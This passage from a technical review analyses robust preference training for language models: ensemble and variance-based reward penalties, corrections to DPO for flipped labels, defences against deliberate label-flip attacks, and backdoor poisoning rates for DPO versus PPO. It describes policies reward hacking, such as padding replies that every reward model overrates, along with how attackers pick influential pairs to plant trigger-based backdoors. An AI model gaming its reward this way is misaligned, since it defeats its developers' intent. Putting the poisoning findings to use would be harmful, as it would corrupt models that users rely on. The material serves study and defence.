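The paper's formula for the optimal policy multiplies the reference probability by exp(reward/(βs²)). This is wrong when s² differs between answers, because adding a constant to all rewards would change the formula's policy but not which policy is best. Suppose two answers are equally likely under the reference model, their variances are 1 and 4, and β is 1. The formula gives the lower-variance answer a probability of 68% if both rewards are 1, but 32% if both are −1. The training algorithm doesn't use this formula, so the error doesn't affect the experiments.

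Banerjee and colleagues also prove that their method is no more likely than ordinary training to produce a policy worse than the reference model. The proof uses a simpler squared penalty and assumes that the errors in the answers' rewards are independent and normally distributed with a mean of zero. A bias that raises the scores of all long answers violates this assumption because the errors aren't independent and don't average zero.

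In the experiments, they trained 80 policies with each method in seven settings, which is far more repetition than in most of this work. Average quality was statistically indistinguishable between the methods, but the variance-based penalty made results more consistent. The table gives the share of policies estimated to be worse than the reference model:

| Policy | Source of the reward | Ordinary PPO | Variance-based penalty |
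|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | ten reward heads | 29% | 5% |
| Mistral-7B | Gemini 1.5 Flash | 48% | 41% |
| Mistral-7B | Gemini 2.0 Flash | 36% | 7% |
| Mistral-7B | DeepSeek-V3 | 18% | 6% |
| Qwen2.5-0.5B | Gemini 1.5 Flash | 29% | 24% |
| Qwen2.5-0.5B | Gemini 2.0 Flash | 39% | 16% |
| Qwen2.5-0.5B | DeepSeek-V3 | 29% | 24% |

In the six settings without reward heads, a language model gave each text a range for its aesthetic value. The researchers defined the true reward as the midpoint of that range and trained on rewards drawn at random from it. The errors therefore average zero and the reported variance is exactly right, neither of which holds for real reward models.

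Only the GPT-2 setting tests errors that a reward model has learned. Its ten linear heads share a frozen network and were trained on the same labels for only half a pass over the data, so much of their disagreement may be left over from their random starting weights.

The comparison also doesn't separate the effect of varying the penalty between answers from the effect of its overall strength. Ordinary PPO used a penalty coefficient of 1, while the variance of the heads' scores averaged more than 4 on RewardBench answers, so the new penalty was probably several times stronger on average. A stronger uniform penalty might also have made the results more consistent. When the researchers narrowed the reward range from 1–100 to 1–10, the advantage in consistency shrank. They attribute this to smaller differences in variance between answers, but the variances also shrank, which weakened the penalty.

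### Errors that every model shares

The results so far mostly concern errors that differ between models, but Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023), in *Helping or Herding?*, studied what happens when the models make the same errors. At each of three sizes, they pretrained five T5 language models that differed only in their random seed. For each of three tasks, they then fine-tuned every T5 model into five reward models using different seeds, which gave 25 reward models per size and task. The tasks were acting as a helpful assistant, summarizing Reddit posts, and writing summaries that are true to their source.

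On held-out data like the training data, the 25 models were about equally accurate, with a standard deviation between 0.3 and 1.2 percentage points. They differed much more in which of 16 candidate answers they scored highest. Two reward models from different pretraining runs disagreed more than half the time, on both the assistant task and the Reddit summaries. Models from the same pretraining run overrated one another's top-scoring answers, which suggests that pretraining gave them some of the same errors.

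Ensembles from different pretraining runs accordingly did better than ensembles that differed only in fine-tuning, and both did better than single reward models. Most developers can't afford to pretrain several language models, though, and Coste and colleagues' ensembles all started from one pretrained network. Eisenstein and colleagues also found that using the lowest score worked less well than using the mean, the median or the mean minus one standard deviation. Hahami and colleagues suggest that the minimum works poorly when an ensemble is small or its members are too alike, because it ignores every score but one.

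Even the most diverse ensembles did not prevent some kinds of reward hacking. Policies trained for factual summaries wrote summaries that were too short, and policies trained for general summary quality wrote ones that were too long. The assistant overused formulaic answer formats. In one example, every reward model gave a good score to a long reply that didn't answer the question.

A little algebra shows why no rule of this kind can remove a fully shared error. Write head i's score for an answer as r + b + eᵢ, where r is the true reward, b is a bias that every head has learned and eᵢ is the head's own error. Then

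lowest score = r + b + (lowest eᵢ)

mean − c · variance = r + b + (mean of eᵢ) − c · (variance of eᵢ)

The bias b passes through both rules unchanged. The length bias in the earlier example adds 1 to the margin of the longer of two equally good answers. With β at 0.1, this multiplies the longer answer's odds under the optimal policy by e¹⁰, or about 22,000. The variance-based penalty doesn't detect the bias either, because the heads agree on it. A larger β would limit the damage, but also what the policy learns from correct labels.

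Pessimism can even make a shared bias more influential, because plentiful labels with a consistent bias make the heads agree, which keeps the penalty small. Suppose a good answer on a rare topic has a true reward of 2, and the heads' scores for it average 2 with a standard deviation of 1. A padded answer has a true reward of 1, but a shared length bonus of 0.8 raises its average score to 1.8, with a standard deviation of only 0.1. The average ranks the good answer first. Subtracting half the variance puts the padded answer first, by about 1.8 to 1.5. Taking the lowest of five heads' scores also favors the padded answer, by about 1.7 to 0.8 on average.

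Pessimism can reduce the bias if at least one head doesn't share it, for instance because that head learned from other annotators. Suppose two answers are equally good, but four biased heads score the long one 0.5 and the short one −0.5, while an unbiased head scores both 0. Averaging the heads gives the long answer a lead of 0.8. Taking the lowest score for each answer gives 0 for the long one and −0.5 for the short one, which cuts the lead to 0.5. Some of the lead remains because the minimum corrects overrating but not underrating. The variance penalty leaves the lead at 0.8, since the heads disagree equally about both answers.

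Yan and colleagues propose building such an ensemble from reward models with different base models and training data, but they haven't yet trained a policy on one. Hahami and colleagues mention using uncertainty differently, to send hard cases to a stronger AI judge. The judge could add information the heads lack, but if all the heads shared a bias, they would agree and the case wouldn't be sent.

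## Correcting DPO for flipped labels

The simplest corrections to DPO's loss need one extra number, the flip rate ε, and assume that flips hit every pair equally often.

### Two corrections with opposite effects

Conservative DPO (cDPO), which Eric Mitchell proposed in a 2023 note, trains each pair partly on the reversed label. This is label smoothing:

cDPO loss = −(1−ε) log σ(m) − ε log σ(−m)

Because log σ(−m) = log σ(m) − m, this equals the ordinary loss plus εm. The pair weight is therefore σ(−m) − ε.

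Chowdhury, Kini and Natarajan (2024), in *Provably Robust DPO*, subtract the reversed loss instead of adding it. Their method, rDPO, uses

rDPO loss = [−(1−ε) log σ(m) + ε log σ(−m)] / (1−2ε)

This simplifies to the ordinary loss minus εm/(1−2ε), so the pair weight is σ(−m) + ε/(1−2ε).

A third option puts the flips into the probability of the recorded label and minimises −log[(1−ε)σ(m) + εσ(−m)]. Copas proposed this exact likelihood for logistic regression in 1988. With ε = 0.2, the weights are:

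| Margin | Ordinary DPO | cDPO | rDPO | Exact likelihood |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| −3 | 0.953 | 0.753 | 1.286 | 0.119 |
| 0 | 0.500 | 0.300 | 0.833 | 0.300 |
| +3 | 0.047 | −0.153 | 0.381 | 0.035 |

A negative weight pushes the margin down. With cDPO, the weight becomes negative when the margin exceeds log((1−ε)/ε), or 1.39 at ε = 0.2. This limits overconfidence but doesn't undo the flips. Random flips at 20% shrink a true margin of 2.94 to 1.21. cDPO's label smoothing acts like a second round of flips and shrinks it further, to 0.67.

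rDPO raises the weight of every pair, including the flipped ones. It works because the correct labels get the same increase and outnumber the flipped ones. Suppose 100 labels for a pair should all favour the first answer, which leads by 3, but 20 of them are flipped. The 80 correct labels push the margin up with a total weight of 30.5, and the 20 flipped ones push it down with 25.7. The difference is 4.7, the same as 100 correct labels would give under the ordinary loss. With the flips, the ordinary loss would push the margin down by 15.3.

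The same cancellation holds at any margin. A true label stays as it is with probability 1−ε and flips with probability ε, so its average rDPO loss is

(1−ε) · rDPO(m) + ε · rDPO(−m) = [(1−ε)² − ε²]/(1−2ε) · (−log σ(m)) = −log σ(m)

The terms in log σ(−m) cancel, and (1−ε)² − ε² equals 1−2ε, so on average rDPO minimises the loss that clean labels would have given.

Chowdhury and colleagues object that the exact likelihood lacks this property. Its value does differ from the clean loss, but with enough labels its minimum is in the right place. If a share q of the recorded labels favours an answer, both methods fit

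σ(m) = (q − ε)/(1 − 2ε)

For the 77% in the earlier example, this gives 0.57/0.6 = 0.95, the true preference probability.

### A loss without a lower bound

The rDPO loss is right on average, but that helps little when a pair has only one label. As the margin m grows, the ordinary loss approaches zero, while rDPO subtracts εm/(1−2ε) from it and so falls without limit. At ε = 0.2, the loss for a pair is about −10 at a margin of 30 and −100 at a margin of 300. A model flexible enough to fit each pair separately can therefore keep lowering the loss by raising the margin of every recorded label, right or wrong.

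Collecting several labels per pair helps only if the labels disagree enough. The formula for σ(m) has a finite solution only if q is below 1−ε, so at ε = 0.2 fewer than 80% of the labels can favour the same answer. If each label has a 77% chance of favouring an answer, nine or ten out of ten labels will favour it about 29% of the time, and the loss for that pair then has no minimum.

Shared parameters limit how far a model can fit each pair separately, but they don't guarantee that the rDPO loss has a minimum. In a model whose score is a weighted sum of features, multiplying all the weights by the same number scales every margin. Once the margins are large, scaling them up further lowers the loss whenever the pairs where the model contradicts the label contribute less than a fraction ε of the total absolute margin. A dataset with fewer flips than the developer assumed can easily meet this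 condition.

Chowdhury and colleagues avoid the problem in their theory by limiting the size of the parameters. In practice, developers also stop training after a fixed number of steps, so the result depends partly on when they stop. The exact likelihood is safer in this respect because its loss never falls below zero and the weight it gives each pair shrinks as the margin grows.

### What the error bound means

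For a policy with fixed features, d parameters and n preference pairs, Chowdhury and colleagues prove that the error in rDPO's parameters is at most of order

1/(1−2ε) · √(d/n)

The first factor is 1.25 when 10% of labels are flipped, 5 at 40% and 50 at 49%. Its square is the familiar factor by which flips multiply the number of labels needed. This square reaches 2,500 at 49% and grows without limit as ε approaches one half.

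With ε at 0.49, every pair has a weight between 24.5 and 25.5, so the updates from correct and flipped labels are large and nearly cancel. The policy learns from the small difference that remains. Any chance imbalance between correct and flipped labels therefore has a large effect on the policy, which causes the error.

The bound also assumes that the answers in the dataset cover every direction in which features can differ and that the developer knows ε. For neural networks that learn their own features, the bound has a second term that doesn't vanish with more data.

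### A wrong guess of the flip rate

Developers rarely know ε. The next table shows the fitted margin for a pair with a true margin of 2.94 when the real flip rate is 20%, given unlimited labels:

| Assumed flip rate | cDPO | rDPO |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 1.21 | 1.21 |
| 10% | 0.92 | 1.64 |
| 20% | 0.67 | 2.94 |
| 22% | 0.62 | 4.01 |
| 25% | 0.55 | no finite margin |

If the guessed flip rate is too low, rDPO corrects only part of the margin shrinkage caused by flipped labels. Guessing too high is worse, because the correction soon requires a preference probability above 1, which no margin can produce. cDPO avoids this problem, but a higher guess always makes its margins smaller.

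Even if the average flip rate is correct, it can be wrong for every individual pair. Suppose half the pairs have no flipped labels and the other half have a 40% flip rate. If developers set ε to the 20% average, rDPO has no finite optimal margin for a clean pair with a true preference of 95%, and it gives a noisy pair with the same true preference a margin of 0.62 instead of 2.94.

Simulations in *Reliability-Weighted Direct Preference Optimization* include all three corrections. The table gives the relative error in the fitted weights under random flips, after tuning each method on clean validation labels:

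| Flips | Ordinary DPO | cDPO | rDPO | Exact likelihood |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0.162 | 0.239 | 0.445 | 0.311 |
| 10% | 0.364 | 0.443 | 0.219 | 0.212 |
| 20% | 0.563 | 0.612 | 0.303 | 0.289 |
| 30% | 0.728 | 0.756 | 0.436 | 0.404 |
| 40% | 0.872 | 0.884 | 0.667 | 0.634 |

As the derivation predicts, cDPO does worse than no correction at every flip rate. The exact likelihood does slightly better than rDPO throughout. Both do much worse than ordinary DPO on clean labels, because they correct for flips that aren't there.

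### Tests of rDPO on language models

Chowdhury and colleagues tested rDPO on writing positive continuations of film reviews. GPT-2 Large wrote four continuations for each opening, and a sentiment classifier scored them between 0 and 1. The researchers kept 12,000 pairs with a clear difference in score, used 10,000 for training and flipped 40% of the labels. After 1,000 steps, the average score was 0.88 with DPO, 0.83 with cDPO and 0.99 with rDPO, which matched DPO trained on clean labels. When the researchers instead trained a separate reward model and then used PPO, the same correction raised the score from 0.78 to 0.94.

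This task suits rDPO unusually well. The researchers gave it the true flip rate and left out near ties. The constant upward push also does no harm, because a policy can hardly be too positive. Dialogue is a harder test because people's preferences are more mixed and the best answer is rarely the most extreme one.

For dialogue they used HH-RLHF without adding flips. They tried four values of ε for rDPO, chose 0.1 by its accuracy on part of the test set, and then used the same value for cDPO. The table gives the improvement over the starting policy in win rate against the dataset's preferred answers:

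| Policy | Judge | DPO | cDPO | rDPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 Large | Llama-2-13B-chat | 22.2% | 18.3% | 24.3% |
| Llama-2-7B | GPT-4 | 45.8% | 39.2% | 51.2% |

The order is the same for both policies, but the results have no error ranges, and rDPO had some advantage because its ε was chosen on test data.

### Hedging against a range of label distributions

Some methods avoid assuming a flip rate and allow the data to differ from the true preferences by a limited amount. Dr. DPO, introduced in 2024, does this by changing how much each pair counts. Its objective is

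−β′ log [average over pairs of σ(m)^(1/β′)]

The pair weight is σ(−m)σ(m)^(1/β′), divided by the average in the brackets. When β′ is very large, this approaches the ordinary DPO weight. When β′ is 1, pairs with m = −3 and m = +3 have the same weight, because σ(m)σ(−m) is 0.045 for both. Ordinary DPO gives the pair with m = −3 twenty times the weight of the other.

The objective has the same form as the formula behind the pessimistic rewards, with the loss in place of the reward. Taking the lowest value is pessimistic for a reward but optimistic for a loss, so Dr. DPO gives more weight to the pairs that the model already fits. This suits random flips better than a worst-case weighting, which would emphasise the pairs with the highest loss, many of which are flipped.

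Kim, Verma and colleagues (2025), in *Lightweight Robust Direct Preference Optimization*, hedge against errors in the label probabilities alone. Their method, DPO-PRO, starts from a soft label q, such as the share of annotators who prefer answer 1. It then lets an adversary replace q with any probability p that satisfies

(p − q)² ≤ ρ · q(1−q)

where ρ sets the size of the allowed range. The adversary's best choice is to move p as far as possible against the answer that the model currently favours:

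p = q − √(ρq(1−q)) if the model favours answer 1, and q + √(ρq(1−q)) if it favours answer 2

Values below 0 become 0, and values above 1 become 1. If m is answer 1's lead over answer 2, the pair's weight is p − σ(m), which takes almost no extra computation.

With ρ at 0.1, DPO-PRO fits a margin of 2.00 instead of 2.94 for a soft label of 95%, and 0.22 instead of 0.85 for one of 70%. For any soft label between about 35% and 65%, the fitted margin is exactly zero. DPO-PRO therefore restrains the policy most where annotators are divided, which is where Zhang and colleagues found standard reward models too decisive, but it can't restore margins that flipped labels have already shrunk.

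If each pair has one hard label, q is 0 or 1, the allowed range has zero width and DPO-PRO is identical to DPO. Kim and colleagues suggest smoothing such labels first, say to 90% and 10%. But for a flipped label that the model contradicts at a margin of −3, the adversary then moves p from 0.90 to 0.995. This raises the weight from 0.853 with smoothing alone to 0.947, almost its value in ordinary DPO. Optimizing for the worst case therefore gives more weight to labels that contradict the model than smoothing alone does, which is a disadvantage if those labels are wrong.

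Kim and colleagues report that their method is more robust than earlier DPO variants on UltraFeedback. They simulate noise by moving each soft label towards its opposite. This reproduces the average effect of random flips, but not the individual reversed labels that a developer with one label per pair faces.

A developer can also be pessimistic about the reward rather than the labels. Kim and colleagues cite earlier work that builds a set of plausible rewards from the preference data and optimises the policy pessimistically over that set. If the set comes from an ordinary fit to flipped labels, more data narrows it around the shrunken margins, just as more data makes reward heads agree on them.

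### A reliability for each pair

*Reliability-Weighted Direct Preference Optimization*, published in October 2026, replaces the overall flip rate with a reliability w for each pair:

P(recorded label) = wσ(m) + (1−w)σ(−m)

At w = 1 this is ordinary DPO, at w = 0.5 the label has no effect, and at w = 0 training uses the reversed label. The pair weight is

(2w−1)σ(m)σ(−m) / [wσ(m) + (1−w)σ(−m)]

Small changes in w greatly affect the weight on contradicted labels. At a margin of −3, lowering w from 1 to 0.9 cuts the weight from 0.953 to 0.262.

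The method, RW-DPO, penalizes values of w below 1, much as R3M penalizes its corrections. The penalty is a function of −log w that levels off once w is small enough. RW-DPO first divides each margin by a robust measure of the spread of all margins, so that the weights don't depend on how far training has progressed. With the settings used in the language-model tests, every pair above −0.85 on this scale keeps its full weight, a pair at −2 gets w = 0.64, and no pair falls below 0.54. RW-DPO could reverse labels with other settings, but with these it only reduces their influence.

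A single label provides limited evidence about whether it was flipped. The paper proves that even when the true preferences are known, and a label is equally likely beforehand to be flipped or correct, the best possible test is wrong with probability 1/(1+e^|m|), where m is the true margin. That is 27% at a margin of 1 and 5% at a margin of 3. Finding every flip among n pairs requires margins of about log n, which is roughly 10 for 20,000 pairs.

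The paper also proves that RW-DPO recovers the direction of the true preferences and identifies all but a vanishing share of the flipped labels, even if the share of labels that are flipped stays constant as the data grow. This guarantee is stronger than R3M's, but it requires fixed features, margins that grow with the dataset and a starting policy that already points in nearly the right direction. The guarantee also doesn't cover the settings used in the language-model tests. If flips depend on a feature of the answers, they can make the starting direction wrong, and RW-DPO then stays close to that wrong direction.

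*CompassDPO* (Liu, Yang and colleagues, 2026) decides how much of the reversed label to mix into each pair. Reversing a pair's label would lower its loss by −m, so the method selects the pairs with the most negative margins in each batch. For a mixing share w, the pair weight is σ(−m) − w, which is cDPO with a separate flip rate for each pair. A fixed budget limits the average w in a batch, and mixing starts only after 30% of training, when the margins are more informative. The method then pulls the highest losses in the batch partway down to a threshold, which further reduces the influence of those pairs.

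Both methods use the policy's own margins to find bad labels, so they have the same weakness as voting by reward models. If the policy has learned a bias, its margins make correct labels look suspicious.

### Results with and without added flips

The RW-DPO tests used a Qwen2.5-1.5B model and 19,852 pairs from UltraFeedback, with 0% to 30% of the labels flipped at random. Skywork-Reward-V2-Llama-3.1-8B, a reward model, compared the answers to 2,000 prompts with those of a DPO policy trained on the unflipped labels. A win rate of 50% means equal quality. rDPO and cDPO received the true flip rate. PLC-DPO, another 2026 method, estimates whether each pair is correct, flipped or tied and mixes the corresponding losses. The figures are averages over three seeds after two passes over the data:

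| Method | 0% flips | 10% | 20% | 30% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | 50.0 | 45.9 | 41.7 | 34.5 |
| cDPO | – | 43.9 | 36.6 | 29.9 |
| rDPO | – | 49.4 | 46.6 | 40.0 |
| PLC-DPO | 53.8 | 53.7 | 54.2 | 54.0 |
| RW-DPO | 52.8 | 53.4 | 53.7 | 55.1 |

DPO declined steadily, while RW-DPO and PLC-DPO stayed above clean-label DPO throughout. rDPO, which is given the flip rate, recovered about a third to four-fifths of what DPO lost relative to the 50% baseline, depending on that rate.

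Liu and colleagues tested CompassDPO on PKU-SafeRLHF with the safety labels and four base models. GPT-4.1 mini judged which answers were better. Without any added flips, the win rates were:

| Method | Pythia-2.8B | Llama-3.2-3B | Llama-3-8B | Qwen2.5-7B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | 44.2 | 73.7 | 69.2 | 75.8 |
| cDPO | 45.3 | 72.9 | 59.5 | 67.7 |
| rDPO | 46.5 | 81.3 | 82.1 | 82.7 |
| Dr. DPO | 57.4 | 83.8 | 82.5 | 88.9 |
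| CompassDPO | 59.9 | 85.5 | 84.0 | 90.2 |

CompassDPO came first on all four models, but led Dr. DPO by only 1.3 to 2.5 points. The paper's attack success rates suggest a test set of about 800 prompts. Each win rate would then have a sampling error of one to two points, so the consistent order across the models is better evidence than the gap on any one of them.

The researchers also used MD-Judge, a safety classifier, to measure how often the policies gave unsafe answers. For Llama-3-8B, 26.6% of answers were unsafe with DPO, 6.6% with rDPO, 4.4% with Dr. DPO and 4.5% with CompassDPO. As with CleanRM's safety results, more refusals could account for part of the drop. Liu and colleagues also report that CompassDPO's advantage is especially clear when they deliberately flip labels, which they tested at rates up to 30%.

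### How a method can gain while finding few flips

RW-DPO flagged only 30% to 31% of the flipped labels, along with 11% to 13% of the others. Its flags had a precision of 24% when 10% of labels were flipped, 40% at 20% and 50% at 30%. Random flags would have had a precision equal to the flip rate, so the method did better than chance, but at least half of its flags were on unflipped labels.

This is too few to explain the result. If a developer deleted every flagged pair at a 30% flip rate, about 26% of the remaining labels would still be flipped. At 26%, DPO's win rate would be about 38%, interpolating between its results at 20% and 30%, whereas RW-DPO reached 55%. The flagged flips do have the most negative margins, so they influence training more than other flips. But a pair's ordinary weight never exceeds 1 and is already 0.5 at a margin of zero, so this could account for only a few more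 percentage points.

PLC-DPO shows even more clearly that a high win rate doesn't require accurate detection of the added flips. Its final model applied the correction almost equally to flipped and unflipped pairs, yet it matched RW-DPO's win rate. Both methods also beat DPO without any added flips, though some of that gain may come from correcting errors already in UltraFeedback.

A more likely explanation is that these methods move the policy further in the direction that most labels support. Once the policy has learned a rough ranking of the responses, contradictory labels limit further movement, whether they are flips, honest minority votes or hard cases. Reducing their weight lets the policy move further, much as longer training would. After one pass over unflipped labels, RW-DPO reached a win rate of 48.8% against the two-pass DPO policy, while DPO reached 37.8%.

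The methods with higher win rates weren't better at telling which answer in a pair people prefer. On held-out pairs with correct labels, RW-DPO trained with 30% of labels flipped ordered 61.2% correctly, compared with 65.3% for DPO. cDPO had the highest accuracy, 66.9%, and the lowest win rate.

This explanation would also account for how the simpler methods rank in both papers. cDPO pushes margins back down and usually does worse than DPO, while rDPO keeps pushing them up and does better, even when no flipped labels are added. Comparing policies at the same distance from the reference model would test the explanation. The choice of judge also matters, because a reward model may score longer or more elaborate answers higher, and a policy tends to write more of these as it moves further from the reference model.

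RW-DPO's steady win rate also depends on the second pass over the data. After one pass, its win rate fell from 46.2% at 10% flips to 31.6% at 30%, a steeper decline than DPO's, from 33.6% to 26.4%. The one-pass runs used a different threshold for reducing weights, so the two sets of results aren't fully comparable. But at 30% flips, the win rate was 31.6% after one pass and 55.1% after two, a large enough difference that someone should repeat the experiment before developers rely on the result.

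### Deliberate flips

Random flips leave most labels correct, but an attacker can choose the pairs that do the most damage. Yang, Xu and Lai (2026) study an attacker who can reverse up to K of N labels in *Robust Direct Preference Optimization Under Preference Label-Flip Attacks*. They assume a log-linear policy, in which an answer's probability is proportional to the exponential of a weighted sum of fixed features.

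Let v be the difference between the features of the two answers in a pair, with the preferred answer first. The gradient of the pair's loss with respect to the policy's parameters is −βσ(−m)v. If the attacker reverses the label, both m and v change sign, and the gradient becomes βσ(m)v. The change is

βσ(m)v + βσ(−m)v = βv

because σ(m) and σ(−m) always add up to one. The parameters have dropped out, so a flip shifts the gradient by the same amount at every step of training. Its size, β‖v‖, is also the same whichever answer the label favours. A developer can therefore calculate before training how much damage each flip could do, without knowing which labels are wrong.

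Trim-K DPO removes the K pairs with the largest possible impact and trains on the rest. If δ is the largest impact among the remaining pairs, an attacker can shift the average gradient by at most Kδ/(N−K). A softer version gives the K pairs less weight instead of removing them. Neither version is designed to identify the flipped labels.

Removing pairs changes the gradient even when nobody has attacked the data, so the full bound adds a term for that. Suppose a dataset has 1,000 pairs, ten with an impact of 2 and the rest with an impact of 0.5, and the attacker can flip ten. Without a defence, the attacker can shift the average gradient by up to 10 × 2/1,000 = 0.020. Trimming the ten high-impact pairs reduces that limit to 10 × 0.5/990 = 0.005, but removing them may itself shift the gradient by up to 0.025. The full bound is then 0.030, which is worse than the 0.020 without a defence.

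The same happens with any dataset, because the paper's bound for the effect of trimming already includes the summed impact of the K removed pairs divided by N, which is the most an attacker could achieve against ordinary DPO. The bound a developer can calculate from the impacts alone is therefore never better than the bound for ordinary DPO. A sharper version uses the actual effect of removing the pairs, which may be small if they resemble the rest, but calculating that effect requires clean labels. Yang and colleagues say their guarantee doesn't rank the methods, so the argument for trimming depends on experiments.

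They trained log-linear policies on 160,000 pairs from SHP, a dataset of preferences between human-written answers, and flipped 30% of the labels. They then measured each policy's Kullback–Leibler divergence from a policy trained on the original labels, over sets of 100 candidate answers. When the attacker flipped the pairs with the largest impact, the divergence was 0.155 for DPO, 0.064 for the softer version and 0.018 for Trim-K. This is the best possible case for trimming, because the defence removes exactly the pairs the attacker chose.

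The gain was much smaller against an attack that steers the policy towards a chosen target. With an extra penalty for moving the parameters away from their starting values, ordinary DPO had a divergence of 0.130 and Trim-K had 0.118. In tests on three more datasets, the versions with this penalty came closer to the clean policy than DPO did when the attacker could flip 20% to 30% of the labels. When the attacker could flip fewer, the defence's side effects could do more harm than the attack. This is a serious limitation, since a real attacker would more plausibly control a small share of the labels.

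The guarantee holds only if K is at least the true number of flips, and overestimating K discards more correct data. It also covers only reversed labels, not attacks that rewrite answers. In a full language model, a flip still shifts the gradient by the slope of the margin, but that slope changes as the network learns. A pair that looked harmless before training may have a large impact later, so the initial ranking is no longer reliable. Yang and colleagues have tried small nonlinear policies but leave guarantees for them to future work.

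## A separate reward model or DPO under the same corruption

Most corrections to DPO's loss depend only on the margin, which is the difference between two implicit rewards. For a separate reward model, the margin is the difference between two reward scores, so a developer can use label smoothing, the rDPO correction, R3M's cap or trimming with either method. Bukharin and colleagues did this with R3M, and Chowdhury and colleagues also applied the rDPO correction to a reward model.

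### What transfers and what doesn't

The formulas transfer from a separate reward model to DPO, but the settings may not. With λ = 0.8, R3M's cap takes effect when a margin falls below −1.39, which can easily happen early in reward training. In DPO, the margin is β times a difference in log-ratios. With β at 0.1, it reaches −1.39 only after the policy has cut the odds of the preferred answer against the other by a factor of 4¹⁰, or about a million. This is less extreme than it sounds, because the probability of a long answer is a product of hundreds of factors. Still, the same λ can flag very different pairs in reward training and DPO.

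A separate reward model doesn't depend on β, so a developer who suspects that flipped labels have shrunk its margins can lower β and repeat only the policy training. In DPO, β is part of the loss, so changing it means training on the labels again.

A developer can also test a separate reward model before policy training starts, and discard it if it gives the longer of two equally good answers a higher score. DPO's implicit reward can score any answer too, and *RewardUQ* even estimated its uncertainty, but this is possible only after the policy has learned from the labels. During policy training, a reward model scores answers the policy has just written, whereas standard DPO trains only on the answers in the dataset. A reward model with several heads can also estimate how uncertain those scores are.

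When a reward model scores new answers, policy training can find and exploit its mistakes on answers unlike any that annotators compared. DPO avoids this search. It also takes less compute, since it needs no separate reward model and doesn't sample answers during training. But with DPO, every bad label affects the policy directly.

Testing the reward model first helps only if the tests cover the problem. A reward model that has learned to favour harmful answers when a prompt contains a hidden trigger will pass any test that doesn't include the trigger.

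### One estimation problem, two coverage requirements

Zhou, Wu and Orabona (2025), in *A Unified Theoretical Analysis of Private and Robust Offline Alignment*, show that the two routes face the same statistical problem under simplified assumptions. Suppose the true reward is a weighted sum of known features, and let x be the difference between the features of two answers. Then

P(answer 1 preferred) = σ(θᵀx)

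This is logistic regression. For a reward model, θ contains the reward weights. For DPO with a log-linear policy, θ is β times the difference between the optimal policy's parameters and the reference model's. In both cases, a bound on the error in θ therefore also bounds how far the trained policy falls short of the optimal policy.

The attacker in this analysis can inspect the dataset and set a share α of the labels at will. If there are no other flips, the error in θ is at most of order

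(1/γ) · (√α + √(d/n))

for d features and n pairs. Here γ is σ(B)σ(−B), and B is the largest possible margin. More data shrinks the second term but not the first.

For a reward model with limited data coverage, this improves on Mandal and colleagues' guarantee, because the bound grows with the square root of the corrupted share instead of the fourth root. But the older guarantee covers a stronger attacker, who can also alter the features. When the only corruption is random flips, Zhou and colleagues also improve the guarantee for rDPO. Under their analysis, halving the bound on the policy's shortfall takes four times as much data, compared with 16 times under Chowdhury and colleagues' analysis.

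The analysis gets the policy's shortfall by multiplying the error in θ by a factor that depends on what the data cover. This factor grows with √κ, where κ compares how much a policy's answers vary in each direction with how much the answers in the data vary in that direction.

For example, suppose answers in the data have an average squared difference of 1 in formality but only 0.01 in technical depth. If the target policy differs from the reference policy only in formality, again by 1, κ is 1. For another policy in the class, whose answers differ from one another by 1 in technical depth, κ is 100. The guarantee for the reward-model route uses only the target policy's κ, while the one for DPO uses the largest κ of any policy in the class, so DPO's factor √κ is at least 10.

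This advantage comes from pessimism, which a reward model alone doesn't provide. The algorithm in the analysis chooses the policy that does best under the least favourable θ in a confidence region, and the developer needs to know α to set the region's size. Without pessimism, the guarantee for the reward-model route also requires data that cover every direction.

The results are upper bounds, so they don't prove that either route is more robust, and DPO may not do worse even though its bound is larger. Zhou and colleagues cite earlier work showing that standard DPO needs the broader coverage, but that result concerns missing data, not corrupted labels. The √α in their bound may also be too pessimistic, since the best known lower bound is only of order α.

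The bounds also have large constants. If no margin exceeds 3, 1/γ is about 22. With 10% of labels corrupted, the first term is then 7.0 before the coverage factor, but two policies can differ by at most 3 in expected reward. The bounds are therefore more useful for showing how damage grows than for estimating its size.

The theorem also does not show that a robust loss helps against this attacker. Without random flips to correct, the analyzed method is ordinary maximum likelihood, so the guarantee applies to an ordinary reward model or ordinary DPO.

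### Flips before and after privacy noise

Zhou and colleagues also consider annotators who want to keep their preferences private. A program flips each label with a known probability ε before it leaves the annotator, so nobody can be sure what any one person chose. The developer then corrects each label with the same formula as CleanRM, setting both error rates to ε. For preference pairs, this gives the same loss as rDPO.

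An attacker has more influence when acting after the noise is added than before. With ε at 20%, the corrected labels are again 1.33 and −0.33, so changing a label from 0 to 1 after the noise raises its corrected value by 1.67. Making the same change before the noise raises the corrected value by only 1 on average, because the program may flip the label back. In general, acting after the noise multiplies the attacker's influence by 1/(1−2ε), and the corruption term in the bound grows by the same factor.

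This also applies to rDPO when privacy isn't involved, so correcting for accidental flips can make deliberate flips more harmful. If a developer corrects for 20% accidental flips, someone who tampers with the finished dataset has 1.67 times as much influence per label as under ordinary DPO. At an assumed flip rate of 40%, the factor is 5.

To test the effect of the order, the researchers trained GPT-2 Large with rDPO on part of a set of 1,697 pairs of answers about financial decisions. They corrupted 10% of the labels either before or after the privacy noise. The table gives win rates against the starting policy, with standard deviations over five seeds:

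| Privacy flips | Corruption before noise | Corruption after noise |
|---|---|---|
| 27% | 69.6 ± 5.1 | 65.4 ± 5.0 |
| 38% | 64.4 ± 2.8 | 58.6 ± 2.6 |

The results rank as the theory predicts, but the corrupted labels were chosen at random, so the experiment doesn't test an attacker who picks which labels to corrupt. Corrupting labels after the noise was added also left more of them wrong than corrupting them before, about 34% compared with 32% in the first row and 44% compared with 40% in the second. That alone could explain the lower win rates. The experiments didn't include a separate reward model.

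### The 0.5% figure for DPO

Studies of deliberate attacks have compared the two approaches more directly. Most concern backdoors, where a model gives harmful answers when a prompt contains a hidden trigger and behaves normally otherwise.

*Is poisoning a real threat to LLM alignment?* (Pathmanathan, Chakraborty and colleagues, 2024) reports in its abstract that an attacker could plant a backdoor through DPO by poisoning 0.5% of the data, while PPO-based methods required at least 4%. These figures are not directly comparable, because the 4% comes from earlier work by Rando and Tramèr, and the 0.5%, about 212 of 42,537 pairs, was enough only when the attacker selected pairs for their influence on training. With randomly chosen pairs, both methods needed about 4% to 5%. In the paper's own experiments with 10% random poisoning, DPO and PPO gave similar results.

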